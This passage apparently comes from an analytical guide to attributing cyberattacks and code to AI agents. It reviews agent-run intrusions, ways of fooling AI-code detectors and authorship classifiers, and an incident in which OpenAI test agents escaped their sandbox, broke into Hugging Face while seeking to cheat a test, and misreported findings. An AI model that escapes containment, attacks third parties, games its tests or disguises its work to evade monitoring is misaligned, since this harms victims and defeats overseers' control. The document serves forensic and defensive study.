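If a site's operator records too little during a visit, the missing evidence can't be recovered later. An ordinary server log contains addresses, times, requested pages and perhaps a few headers, but no mouse paths or key presses, and usually no copy of the connection's opening message. An operator who suspects a visitor needs to start recording during the visit and keep the raw events as well as any detector's score, so that someone else can test them later. The operator should also run the likely agents through the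 same pages soon afterwards. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed during the FP-Agent experiments, so a comparison made months later could involve a product that behaves differently.

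## Recognising an agent in the traces of a cyberattack

After a break-in, responders work from what the intruder left on the victim's machines, such as command histories, scripts, altered files and logs of when each action happened. They rarely have mouse movements or key presses to examine. The commands may have come from an agent, a person or an ordinary program repeating fixed steps. Since 2025, several companies have reported intrusions in which they believe an agent did most or all of the work, but the quality of their evidence varies a lot.

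### Five clues and their rival explanations

Here is an invented, harmless example of the kind of command that makes responders suspect an agent:

```
echo "===[STEP 3: SAVE THE REPORT]==="
# The last attempt failed because the folder did not exist.
# Create it first, then try again.
mkdir -p reports && cp summary.txt reports/
```

A person at a keyboard would probably type only the last line. An agent that runs many commands at once can use the heading to tell their results apart. The comments explain the model's choice, and models tend to write such explanations whether or not anyone will read them.

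Responders mostly cite five clues, and each has other possible explanations:

| Clue | Ordinary script | Person using a chatbot | Planted clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory comments | The author copied a tutorial | Very likely, since chatbots comment their code | Easy to add |
| Reasoning inside commands | Unlikely, unless it is fixed text | Possible if the person pastes whole replies | Easy to add |
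| Rapid correction after errors | Only for errors the author foresaw | Possible, but slow to keep up for hours | Hard to fake without automation |
| Many actions in parallel | Very common | The chatbot may have written a script | Easy with a script |
| Invented facts | A forgotten placeholder | Likely if nobody checks the reply | Easy to add |

Trent (2026), in *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts*, calls comments, reasoning and unusual sequences of tools increasingly reliable signs of an autonomous agent, but gives no error rates. Trent's main example is JadePuffer, an attack that investigators attributed to an agent partly because of its comments. The case therefore can't test whether comments are a reliable clue. Such a test would need intrusions in which other evidence had already established whether a human or an agent issued the commands. Comments also often lead code detectors to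 label human work as machine-made.

A person using a chatbot is the hardest alternative to rule out, because a model wrote the text in either case. Comments and reasoning in the traces are therefore weak evidence of whether the model acted autonomously. Rapid correction of errors is more informative, provided the fix suits the particular error. A script can retry instantly, but only in ways its author prepared. Someone with a chatbot can handle an unexpected error, but has to copy it into the chatbot, wait for a reply and paste the fix back. An agent can respond to many unexpected errors in a row without those delays.

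Parallel activity alone is weak evidence of an AI agent, since simple scanning programs have long contacted thousands of machines at once. It is stronger evidence when the parallel tasks differ and share their results. In a case from September 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found parallel calls to several AI models and structured text files that passed information between agents and sessions. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours*, the attacker also claimed during ransom negotiations to have used leading AI models. The files are better evidence than the claim, because the attacker might have made it to frighten the victim into paying.

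Invented facts can point to a model whose output nobody checked. After the makers of PHP fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) appeared within days. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them. But people also publish untested code to get attention, and extortionists lie about what they have stolen.

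### GTG-1002 and the provider's records

The company that serves a model can have much more direct evidence than the victim. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points per campaign, for example to approve moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, or to decide which data to keep.

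Anthropic based the estimate on its own records of how the group used Claude, including the number of requests, their pace and the pattern of activity. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic interpreted as a sign that it was analysing stolen material itself instead of explaining it to a person. The records also contained false claims by Claude, which sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

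These records are strong evidence that a model was involved, but the percentage is hard to interpret because Anthropic gave no formula for it. If a person sends six instructions and the model runs 1,000 commands, the model has taken 99.4% of the actions, yet the person may have made every decision about whom to attack and what to steal. Palo Alto Networks says the AI "followed a script" and also "autonomously orchestrated the attack". Both descriptions can be true if people designed the procedure and the model chose the individual steps.

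Several outside researchers were unconvinced. Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, which are details such as internet addresses and file names that other defenders can search for in their own logs, so outsiders could not check its account against a victim's records. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get such reliable cooperation from models that gave everyone else refusals and errors. Others pointed out that the group had relied on widely available hacking tools. Anthropic also had to correct the speed given in its announcement from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

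The lack of indicators is the most serious objection, and the correction strengthens it because the attack's pace was part of the evidence for autonomy. Tentler's doubt was reasonable in 2025, but the agent-run intrusions of 2026 have weakened it. The use of familiar tools is little help in determining who carried out the attack, though it is relevant to how novel the attack was.

### JadePuffer and the captured payloads

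Sysdig, a cloud security company, had to infer an agent's involvement from evidence on the target's side of an attack. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) describes an intruder that entered a server running Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and used it to reach a company's database server. The intruder encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note. Sysdig captured more than 600 payloads, pieces of code the intruder sent to the Langflow server to run. The Langflow server was probably a decoy, since Clark mentions planted text and a file captured inside a "jail". That would explain how Sysdig got such a complete set of payloads.

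Clark concludes from the payloads that a language model drove the operation from start to finish. The first evidence is the commentary. Even short, disposable commands contained explanations of their purpose, and one payload ranked the databases by expected return before deleting them. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but someone pasting from a chatbot could have left the same comments.

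The second line is better evidence of autonomy. Clark gives exact times for one sequence, in which the intruder tried to create an administrator account:

| Time (UTC) | Action |
|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | Created the account, possibly with a blank password record |
| 19:34:36 | Tried to log in and failed |
| 19:34:48 | Tested two possible causes of the failure |
| 19:35:07 | Deleted the account and rebuilt it by a different method |
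| 19:35:18 | Logged in successfully |

The 15-line fix came 31 seconds after the failed login. Clark argues that a person would need much longer to read the error, find the cause and write the correction. This is convincing if the person writes the code unaided, but a practised chatbot user might just manage a fix that fast once, or might have had a second version ready.

That explanation is unlikely for the whole attack because similar corrections kept happening. When a server replied in a different format from the one requested, the next payload could read the new format. When a database could not be deleted because another depended on it, the next payload dealt with the dependency. A script's author could easily have prepared for one such problem, but is unlikely to have foreseen so many unrelated ones.

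Clark's third line of evidence is that the intruder read text planted on the target and acted on it, in sessions weeks apart. This helps rule out a simple scanner, which would have ignored the text, but a person could have read it too. Clark doesn't describe the text or the intruder's reaction, so other investigators can't judge how specific the reaction was.

The fourth is the Bitcoin address in the ransom note, which adds almost nothing to the case for autonomy. The address appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data, but a person could also have copied it and forgotten to replace it. It also belongs to a working wallet with 737 transactions, and someone has moved every deposit straight out again. Clark accepts that the operator may have supplied the address deliberately, and Sysdig couldn't check because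 it couldn't see the agent's instructions.

Other details suggest that nobody was reviewing the work carefully. The payload displayed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it, so the victim couldn't have recovered the data even by paying. According to a comment, the attackers had already backed up the data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup. A model may have invented the backup, but human extortionists have also long bluffed about stolen data, and some write faulty software.

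Clark calls the four lines of evidence independent, but they all come from one company's reading of the same captured activity. Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026) points out that the account rests on a single vendor's report. The intruder also logged in to the database with an administrator's password that Sysdig never saw it steal. A person may have supplied the password and chosen the victim. The payloads are good evidence that an agent carried out the attack once it had access to the database, but they don't support the claim that it ran the attack "end-to-end".

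### What "fully automated" means for exploit_agent

In November 2026, Google reported that it had found a complete attack system, which it calls exploit_agent. *Google a repéré des pirates qui laissent l'IA trouver et exploiter* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the attackers had left the tool on an unprotected server, and *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) adds that it was running when Google found it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the system as part of a wider shift from simple prompting to systems of several autonomous agents.

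The system monitors widely used web software for security updates. When an update appears, it compares the old and new code, identifies the flaw the update fixes, writes an exploit and launches it at systems that haven't installed the update. Google calls the process fully automated because no person has to approve the move from one stage to the next.

Google said the attackers had managed to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human*, reports that the flaws already had patches, so "discovery" here means working out flaws that the software's makers had already found and fixed, using the patches as a guide. Otto makes a broader claim than the Google quote, describing the whole intrusion as running without a person at any stage.

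People still built the system, connected it to the models and ran the server. A configuration file in Russian included an instruction to put API keys, the codes that give software access to a model, in the file and not in a chat. That instruction makes sense only if the developers expected a person to set the system up. The victim data on the server came mainly from French media, entertainment and education sites, which suggests that a person chose the targets. An agent working through a list of vulnerable sites might also have produced this pattern.

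Google also found scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing web shells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. Otto doesn't say whether exploit_agent or people ran these scripts. The Russian comments are the basis for calling the attackers Russian-speaking, and Google didn't name a group or a state. Comments are easy to plant, and an agent can write them in whatever language its instructions use.

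The three reports support different parts of a finding:

| | GTG-1002 | JadePuffer | exploit_agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | The model's provider | A security company | Google and its incident responders at Mandiant |
| Main evidence | Records of the model's use | Payloads captured during the attack | The tool and victim data on the attackers' server |
| Best supported | A model did much of the work | An agent corrected its own errors | The attackers built a process that needs no approval between stages |
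| Role of people | Chose targets and approved major steps | Unknown; may have supplied a password | Built and set up the system; probably chose targets |

An attacker's files can also show that people did more than the first signs suggest. In July 2026, Unit 42 described a Chinese-speaking hacker who used the Chinese model DeepSeek through an open-source agent called Hermes and directed it over the messaging service Telegram. breached.company reports that the agent accidentally published its operator's working folder online, including command histories and the AI's attack logs. The agent had searched for targets and started attacks by itself, but Unit 42 found that the confirmed damage came from manual exploitation. A responder who had seen only the automated probing could easily have attributed the break-ins to the agent too. Investigators of the break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging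 Face that summer also had the agents' own records.

### Traces that recur across campaigns

A single case can't show which clues are common. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, reported Unit 42's findings from several campaigns in which attackers used agents with standard tools. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, reports that there were more than ten of these campaigns between July and September 2026. In each one, the attackers planted a web shell through a vulnerable web application and then handed the work to an agent.

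Headings like the one in the invented example appeared in every campaign, along with unusually descriptive comments. In more than half of the campaigns, the scripts also showed step-by-step reasoning. The agents also reacted to failure. One tried five different ways to gain higher privileges after earlier attempts had failed, and another switched methods when a cloud service rejected its first request.

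People still directed the attacks by setting the objective, providing the first access and making the larger decisions, such as telling the agent to target a payment system. Unit 42 could therefore compare the two kinds of operator, and found a median gap between commands of 23.9 seconds with a person in control and 1.4 seconds with an agent. This comparison is more useful than a general claim that agents are fast, but its value depends on how Unit 42 decided who was in control at each moment. If it partly used speed to decide, that method produced some of the difference.

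Average speed can hide the difference between an agent and a person. The longest campaign Faisal mentions ran for 12 days and included more than 8,000 commands, or roughly one every two minutes, which a person could match for a while. In a shorter attack, an agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 active minutes, an average of one every 10.5 seconds. Responders should look at the gaps between commands within each burst of activity, as with Moltbook's irregular accounts.

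JadePuffer was slow by that standard. The gaps in its 54-second sequence lasted 11 to 19 seconds, roughly 8 to 14 times Unit 42's median for agents. But one of those payloads contained 15 lines of new code, while many commands in an intrusion are only a few words long, so the longer gaps don't make a human intruder likely. A threshold in seconds is therefore of little use without knowing how much the intruder wrote in that time.

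Unit 42 presumably picked these campaigns because they looked like the work of agents, so finding headings and comments in all of them doesn't mean that all agents leave such traces. An agent that wrote terse commands might have been left out of the sample. The figures also don't show how often these traces would wrongly point to an agent. To estimate that, Unit 42 would need to look for them in intrusions by people, including people who use chatbots to write their scripts. The traces still seem reasonable grounds for opening an investigation.

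Commercial interest is another reason for care. Palo Alto Networks and Sysdig sell products meant to stop attacks like these, and Google sells security services. Anthropic gains from a reputation for catching misuse, though a report that criminals used its model also reflects badly on it. Anthropic, Sysdig and Google each presented its case as a first of some kind. Companies have a reason to publish their most dramatic cases and to describe a partly automated attack as autonomous, but that doesn't make the technical evidence false. The captured commands, times and logs deserve more weight than the label in the headline.

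### What a count of incidents can show

*AI Hacking Incidents*, the public record at hackingincidents.ai, collects reports of attacks in which someone states or credibly suspects that the attackers used AI. It gives each one of three grades:

| Grade | What it requires | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The provider, victim, a government or the main investigator states that AI was used and has evidence, such as provider records, recovered prompts or forensic detail | 146 |
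| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces, such as comments or code that a model seems to have written | 110 |
| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or only the attacker's claim | 33 |

On November 17, 2026, the record listed 289 incidents since January 2023. It separately classifies how much of each attack the AI ran, counting 25 as autonomous, 67 as semi-autonomous and 197 as assisting a person.

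A "confirmed" grade means that AI was used, not that an agent acted alone. One confirmed entry from 2024 is a fraud at the engineering company Arup, in which criminals used a deepfake video call. The headline totals don't show how many of the 25 autonomous cases are among the 146 confirmed ones. The top two grades can also be hard to separate. JadePuffer could count as confirmed, because the main investigator published forensic detail, or as strong, because Sysdig inferred the model's role from its code and behaviour.

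Only 57 of the 289 incidents were reported by two or more independent publishers. Another 201 were reported by one, and the remaining 31 are known only through an incident database. A grade of "confirmed" can therefore rest on one company's account of evidence that nobody else has examined.

The number of incidents rose from 80 in 2025 to 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. AI did at least some of the attack work in 16% of the 2025 cases and 45% of the 2026 ones. Attackers probably are using agents more, given how much more capable models have become, but the count can't measure the increase. If companies had reported one attack in ten in 2025 and one in five in 2026, the total would have doubled with no change in the number of attacks. Companies have also become more interested in agents, and may now describe an attack as semi-autonomous when they would earlier have attributed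 it to a person with good tools.

A responder also cannot use the record as a base rate. The 25 autonomous cases are about 9% of the total, but the total includes only incidents in which someone reported or suspected AI use. It leaves out ordinary intrusions, unpublished ones and those in which an agent left nothing that anyone recognised. The chance that an agent was behind a newly discovered break-in could therefore be well above or below 9%.

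## Checking for disguise and imitation

Most of the error rates so far come from tests in which nobody tried to mislead the investigator. Someone who knows what investigators look for can remove some traces and plant others. The value of a piece of evidence therefore depends partly on how hard it would have been to fake.

### Four threats

| Threat | Evidence it weakens most | Evidence more likely to survive |
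|---|---|---|
| An agent made to look human | Missing marks, message and code style, irregular timing | The provider's logs, speeds no person could reach |
| A human posing as an agent | Agent trailers, machine-like comments, an account's description of itself | Records of who gave instructions and when |
| One author or agent made to look like another | Account names, style comparisons, tests that name a model | Login, device and payment records |
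| Records altered after the event | Dates, commit history, saved logs | Copies that other people already held |

The easiest disguise is probably a human posing as an agent. People have posted through agent accounts on Moltbook, and anyone can type an agent's trailer or have a model write the text. The same evidence can also appear without intent to deceive. *ARB* (2026), a dataset for testing text detectors, treats having a model polish human writing as a plausible everyday practice.

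Someone may also alter records that originally gave clear evidence. Git gives each commit an identifier computed from its contents and from the identifier of the commit before it. Rewriting an old commit therefore changes its identifier and those of all later commits. The new history looks normal by itself, but it won't match a copy that another contributor downloaded earlier.

### Programmers who imitated one another

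Research on disguise in code began with human programmers. Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno (2018), in *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style*, distinguished between hiding an author and imitating a chosen one. A forger can hide the author by getting the classifier to attribute the code to anyone else, but imitation succeeds only if the classifier attributes it to the chosen person. Imitation is therefore harder, and it is more dangerous because it directs suspicion at a specific innocent person.

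In one study, researchers asked 28 programmers to study code by two Google Code Jam contestants, then change a program by one to look like the other's work. The researchers tested the results with a classifier that used Caliskan-Islam and colleagues' method and was trained on code by 5, 20 or 50 authors. The programmers weren't told how it worked. On their first attempt, the classifier named the imitated person 61% of the time and failed to name the real author 73% of the time. After the programmers tested their work against the classifier and revised it, the figures rose to 70% and 80%. These figures are rough because the study had only 27 usable forgeries. Small changes were enough, such as new variable names or lines copied from the other contestant, and the vast majority of the programmers didn't change a program's underlying method.

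Another 21 programmers then examined forged and genuine programs, at first without knowing that any were forged. The forgeries fooled them 57% of the time, and they judged 93% of the genuine programs correctly. After a warning, the forgeries fooled them only 24% of the time, but they judged only 76% of the genuine programs correctly. If reviewers with those later error rates examined 1,000 programs, 50 of them forged, they would catch about 38 forgeries and misjudge about 230 genuine programs. If all those mistakes were suspicions of forgery, only about one suspicion in seven would be right.

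In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019), Quiring, Maier and Rieck describe software that automatically disguises who wrote a program. It makes small changes, such as replacing one kind of loop with another, and uses an authorship classifier's scores to choose among them. They used 1,632 programs that 204 people had written to solve the same eight contest problems. The altered programs still gave the same results on the contest's test inputs.

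The software attacked two attribution methods, a version of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues' random forest and a neural network. They had identified the right author 90% and 88% of the time, and the attack reduced both to about 1%. It usually added, removed or changed fewer than five lines in programs that averaged 74. Imitating a chosen person, which the researchers tested on 20 of the programmers, worked less often:

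| What the software tried to do | Success against the random forest | Success against the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the author | 99% | 99% |
| Imitate a chosen person, with two samples of that person's code | 77% | 81% |
| Imitate a chosen person, without samples | 71% | 69% |
| Imitate a chosen person, with samples but no access to the classifier | 52% | |

Fifteen students and professionals told altered programs from originals only 60% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. Reading the code carefully is therefore a poor way to detect this kind of forgery.

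If a detector can answer only "human" or "agent", hiding an agent and imitating a human are the same task, because the detector answers "human" whenever it misses an agent. They become separate tasks when an investigator wants to name the model. Someone imitating a public model has an advantage over someone imitating a person, because they can get as many samples as they want from the model. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) includes this advantage in a test. One model questions a copy of another without limit, then tries to convince a second copy that the two of them are the same model.

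### AI-code detectors on disguised code

*Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) applied a similar attack to CodeGPTSensor, which distinguishes human code from code by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The attack altered both human and machine-written functions, renaming variables and replacing code structures with equivalent ones until the detector misclassified the functions. The researchers then retrained the detector on a mixture of original and altered code.

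| Language | Accuracy on original code | Accuracy on altered code | Accuracy on altered code after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 96.7% | 32.5% | 94.4% |
| Python | 99.2% | 26.0% | 96.9% |

The detector's accuracy probably fell less than the table suggests, because the altered set seems to contain an unusually large share of successful disguises. In a separate experiment, the attack fooled the detector on 54% of the Java functions and 60% of the Python functions it had previously judged correctly, which would leave it about 45% accurate on Java and 40% on Python.

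The detector's errors also differed by language. In Java, it caught only 6.5% of the altered machine-made functions. In Python, it caught 69% of them, but the published scores imply that it also flagged almost every altered human function. Small edits can therefore hide a machine's work or make a person's code look machine-made.

Retraining restored most of the lost accuracy without harming performance on the original code, but the same scores imply that the retrained detector still flagged about 13% of the altered human functions in Java. Retraining generally worked best against the kind of attack used to produce the training examples. The attacks didn't include larger changes, such as splitting a function in two.

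*Droid* (2025), the collection on which Orel and colleagues' benchmark builds, tested detectors on code that models had generated to look human-written. The models were either told to write like a person or trained to prefer human-like solutions. The table gives the share of each kind of code that detectors flagged as machine-made.

| Detector | Disguised machine code flagged | Human code flagged |
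|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 48% | 16% |
| GPTSniffer | 49% | 35% |
| M4 | 73% | 60% |
| CoDet-M4 | 63% | 62% |
| GPTZero | 10% | 47% |
| DroidDetect (larger version) | 92% | 2% |

M4's 73% is less impressive because the detector also flagged a lot of human code. CoDet-M4 flagged human code and disguised machine code almost equally often, so its flags were practically no evidence of machine authorship. GPTZero flagged human code nearly five times as often as disguised machine code, so its flags would have misled anyone who trusted them.

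The researchers retrained GPTSniffer, M4 and CoDet-M4 on their collection. The retrained detectors flagged less human code (3% to 9%) but still caught only 51% to 67% of the disguised code. DroidDetect did much better because its training included disguised examples. However, those examples were probably made with the same methods as the test examples, so its 92% is a best case. On Patterson and colleagues' mixed files, DroidDetect flagged nearly every line.

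In the four-way test by Orel and colleagues, the detectors were also trained on disguised code. The best one labelled 72% of the disguised code "adversarial", 19% "machine" and 7% "human". It labelled 1.3% of human code "adversarial", so that label is quite strong evidence that a machine was involved. But it placed 23% of human code in one of the three categories that involve a machine, most often "hybrid". Its success with disguised code may not carry over to new sources, because the half of the test drawn from unfamiliar sources contained only human and hybrid code.

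Skurla and colleagues' system came fifth of 32 in SemEval's version of this task, with a macro F1 of 0.69, and it too did worst on hybrid code. A detector can therefore do worse on honest collaboration between a person and a model than on a disguise it was trained on.

Even ordinary rewording can make text detectors less reliable. *ARB* cites a test in which detectors scored almost perfectly on ChatGPT's original answers but 12 to 13 percentage points lower on translated, summarised or paraphrased versions.

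### Web agents that try to pass as people

Some web agents offer a "stealth" mode meant to get past website defences. The tests of six web agents on decoy sites included two of these modes, and neither was a reliable disguise. Browser Use's stealth mode failed two defences that its ordinary cloud mode had passed. Crawl4AI, a tool for collecting web pages, got past one more defence in stealth mode but failed two that it had passed without it.

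The stealth modes sometimes made the agents easier to recognise. Crawl4AI changed only some of the details its browser reported, so they contradicted one another. Browser Use connected mostly from data centres in stealth mode, whereas its ordinary cloud mode used addresses that looked like home connections. A classifier using both connection and browser evidence was still almost always right. But it had trained on visits by the same tools in the same modes, so the test doesn't show how well it would recognise a new disguise.

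Behaviour is harder to disguise consistently. The models that Rmus and colleagues trained to match particular human habits passed as human much less often when the classifier used other measures of the same task. Centaur, a model trained on more than 10 million human decisions from over 160 experiments, passed almost equally often on both sets of measures, in 44% of sessions on the first and 43% on the other. Unexpected measures are therefore better at exposing agents trained for a known test than agents that have learned human behaviour more broadly.

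### What is expensive to fake

These results suggest a rough ranking, from cheapest to most expensive:

| Evidence | What a forger needs | Result in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and message style | A setting or one instruction | Detectors lost most of their advantage on Claude Code once messages and changes were matched for size |
| Code layout | A formatter | Authors identified from layout alone fell from 27.5% to 4.5% |
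| Coding style | Software that makes small edits | 99% success at hiding, 52% to 81% at imitating a chosen person |
| Behaviour in a session | A specially trained model and knowledge of the measures | 66% success on known measures, 39% on others |
| A long, consistent history | Months of work, or someone else's account | No direct test |
| Records held by an independent organisation | A break-in or an insider's help | No direct test |

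The studies support the first four rows, but the last two rest mostly on reasoning because nobody in these studies tried to forge a whole history or another organisation's records.

A long history should be harder to forge than one file because every program in it has to pass the classifier. If an imitator who can't test against the classifier succeeds with 52% of programs, and each attempt is independent, the chance that ten programs all pass is 0.52¹⁰, or about 1 in 700. Someone who only wants to hide, and succeeds 99% of the time, would still have about a 90% chance of getting all ten through. A long history therefore protects much better against imitation than against hiding. The calculation exaggerates the protection if some people are easy to imitate, and an imitator with access to the classifier can discard the failures before anyone sees them.

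A forger may also take over an existing history instead of building one, as in the 2021 PHP forgeries. A public history can even help an imitator. In the study by Quiring and colleagues, imitation was more successful against both attribution methods when the imitator had two samples of the target's code. Long histories are most useful for finding when an account's habits changed.

Records kept by an independent organisation deserve more trust because a suspect would have to deceive or break into that organisation to change them. For this reason, GitHub's record of MJ Rathbun's activity is more trustworthy than the personality file that the operator supplied. But an accurate record can still mislead. A login record shows that someone used an account's password but doesn't identify who used it. A hosting site may also display information that the suspect supplied, such as the dates in a commit.

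### Checks for a particular case

An investigator who suspects a disguise should first test the detector on altered copies of code whose authors are known, preferably from the same repository. The copies should include both human and agent work, with changes such as new formatting, different names and a rewrite by another model. A detector's published accuracy is a poor substitute for this test. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) tested related detectors, which judge whether two pieces of code do the same thing. In all 27 combinations of detector and dataset tested in full, performance fell after rewrites that left the code's behaviour unchanged. The original scores didn't reliably predict which detectors would hold up best.

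Suppose a detector flags 60 of 100 known agent commits and 10 of 100 human ones. An unflagged commit is then some evidence of human work, because 90% of human commits go unflagged compared with 40% of agent commits. If the detector flags only 15 of the agent commits after those commits are rewritten, 85% of them go unflagged, and an unflagged commit is almost no evidence of human work. The investigator should also make the same changes to the disputed code. If reformatting it or renaming its variables reverses the result, the result depended on something anyone could have changed.

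Human reviewers need a similar test. The investigator can mix the disputed code with genuine work by the purported author and ask reviewers to judge all of it without knowing which piece is disputed. This shows how often they suspect genuine work. Simko and colleagues found that their participants did so much more often after being warned about forgeries. Using both reviewers and a classifier can also help, because some forgeries in that study fooled every classifier but no people, while others fooled people but no classifier.

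Contradictions between sources of evidence are often more useful than another style score. A forger may change the names and dates in a commit but overlook the hosting site's record of when it arrived. An account's writing style may stay the same while its logins move to a new device. These contradictions can have innocent causes, such as a new laptop or offline work, so the investigator should ask about them before treating them as signs of deception.

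The most valuable step is to look for records that the suspect didn't control:

- the hosting site's log of when it received each change and from which account
- logs from an outside service that built or tested the code
- notification emails that preserve a comment's original wording
- copies of the repository that other contributors downloaded before the dispute
- the provider's record of requests to the model.

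The investigator should also check an agent's transcript against outside records, because an agent or operator able to edit the transcript could have falsified it. Many services delete logs after a few weeks or months, so the investigator should request them early. On receiving a file, the investigator should compute its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and give the hash to someone outside the investigation. The hash can reveal only later changes, so the investigator still needs to find out who could have edited the file earlier.

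## Tracing an unsanctioned agent to its source

A suspect can't easily alter records held by outsiders, but an investigator first has to work out whom to ask for them. The model-sharing site Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026. It shut an intruder out of its servers on July 13 and announced on July 16 that the intruder was an autonomous AI agent, but it couldn't say whose. Four days later, it learned that the source was OpenAI.

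OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well agents find and exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet. They got out through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI was therefore both the provider and the operator, and it hadn't authorised the attack. The technical report by OpenAI gives most of these dates:

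| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to ExploitGym agents; on-call staff let the test continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds signs of an intruder with administrator control of Artifactory |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet |
| July 11 | Agents get into Hugging Face's production servers |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an autonomous agent |
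| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face about its own data |
| July 19 | A new alert starts another investigation at OpenAI |
| July 20 | The two companies connect their investigations |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

### Why Hugging Face suspected an agent

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes many thousands of actions by an intruder across numerous short-lived sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. The intruder kept moving its control channel, and its software looked like a framework for running security-research agents.

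The resemblance to an agent framework is the most useful of these clues, but Hugging Face didn't specify in its disclosure which features it recognised. Ordinary attack software could explain the others. The pace is also inconclusive. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. That is close to the median of 23.9 seconds that Unit 42 measured when people were in control, and a team working in shifts might have kept it up. Hugging Face was right about the agent, but readers of its July 16 announcement had little evidence to check the claim.

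Hugging Face was less accurate about the model. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards reduced for the test. Hugging Face had wrongly suggested either a jailbroken hosted model (one that a user has tricked into ignoring its safety rules) or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its list of possibilities left out an AI company's own experiments, and a closed-set detector has the same weakness when its list doesn't include the real author.

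The number of intruders was also hard to tell from Hugging Face's side. Hundreds of agents that share stolen credentials and one launching point can look like a single intruder. Hugging Face's summary refers to "the agent", but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents joined the attack. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

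Hugging Face used AI to read the logs. The hosted models it tried first refused because the logs were full of attack commands and the models' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. An organisation that might need to investigate an agent should have such a model ready.

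### The records that led to OpenAI

The alert on July 19 concerned unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory, and nothing linked it to Hugging Face at first. While tracing the activity, OpenAI's responders found an outside storage account where the agents had been keeping credentials and attack code. They removed the files from public view but preserved them, and on July 20 found Hugging Face credentials among them. If they had deleted the files, they might have missed the connection to Hugging Face.

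OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its own intruder had taken them. The companies then found two more matches:

| What appeared in both investigations | Why it pointed to OpenAI's agents | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two stolen credentials | OpenAI's agents had them, and so did Hugging Face's intruder | Two intruders stole or bought the same credentials |
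| The hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server | Few outsiders had a reason to use or know it | OpenAI was another victim of the same intruder |
| The outside storage account | Both sets of activity used it | Its login details had leaked, so anyone could have used it |

Each match has another possible explanation, but all three are unlikely to have occurred together by chance. OpenAI could then check its agents' transcripts, which recorded the attack.

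A victim can easily misread the hostname. Intruders often work through other victims' computers, as these agents did, so the name of OpenAI's server could have appeared in a log just because someone had hacked OpenAI too. Hugging Face needed OpenAI's records to tell whether OpenAI was the source of the intrusion or another victim.

The companies made the connection partly by luck. OpenAI says the activity behind the July 19 alert played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone that day, the company might have continued to treat the intrusion as a problem that did not involve it.

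OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. On June 27, its responders traced suspicious network scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. OpenAI rebuilt the server after the discovery on July 5 and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. It says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the message board's significance. So an operator can have evidence about its own agents for weeks without connecting it to an attack on another company.

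### Matching logs from different computers

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside sandbox the agents had used as a base. The sandbox belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and the agents had broken into it too. Hugging Face used these logs to identify the agents' commands and submissions, then looked for matching events in its own logs. It grouped the roughly 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters. The agents had encrypted many of their payloads and split them into pieces, but Hugging Face deciphered most of them with GLM-5.2.

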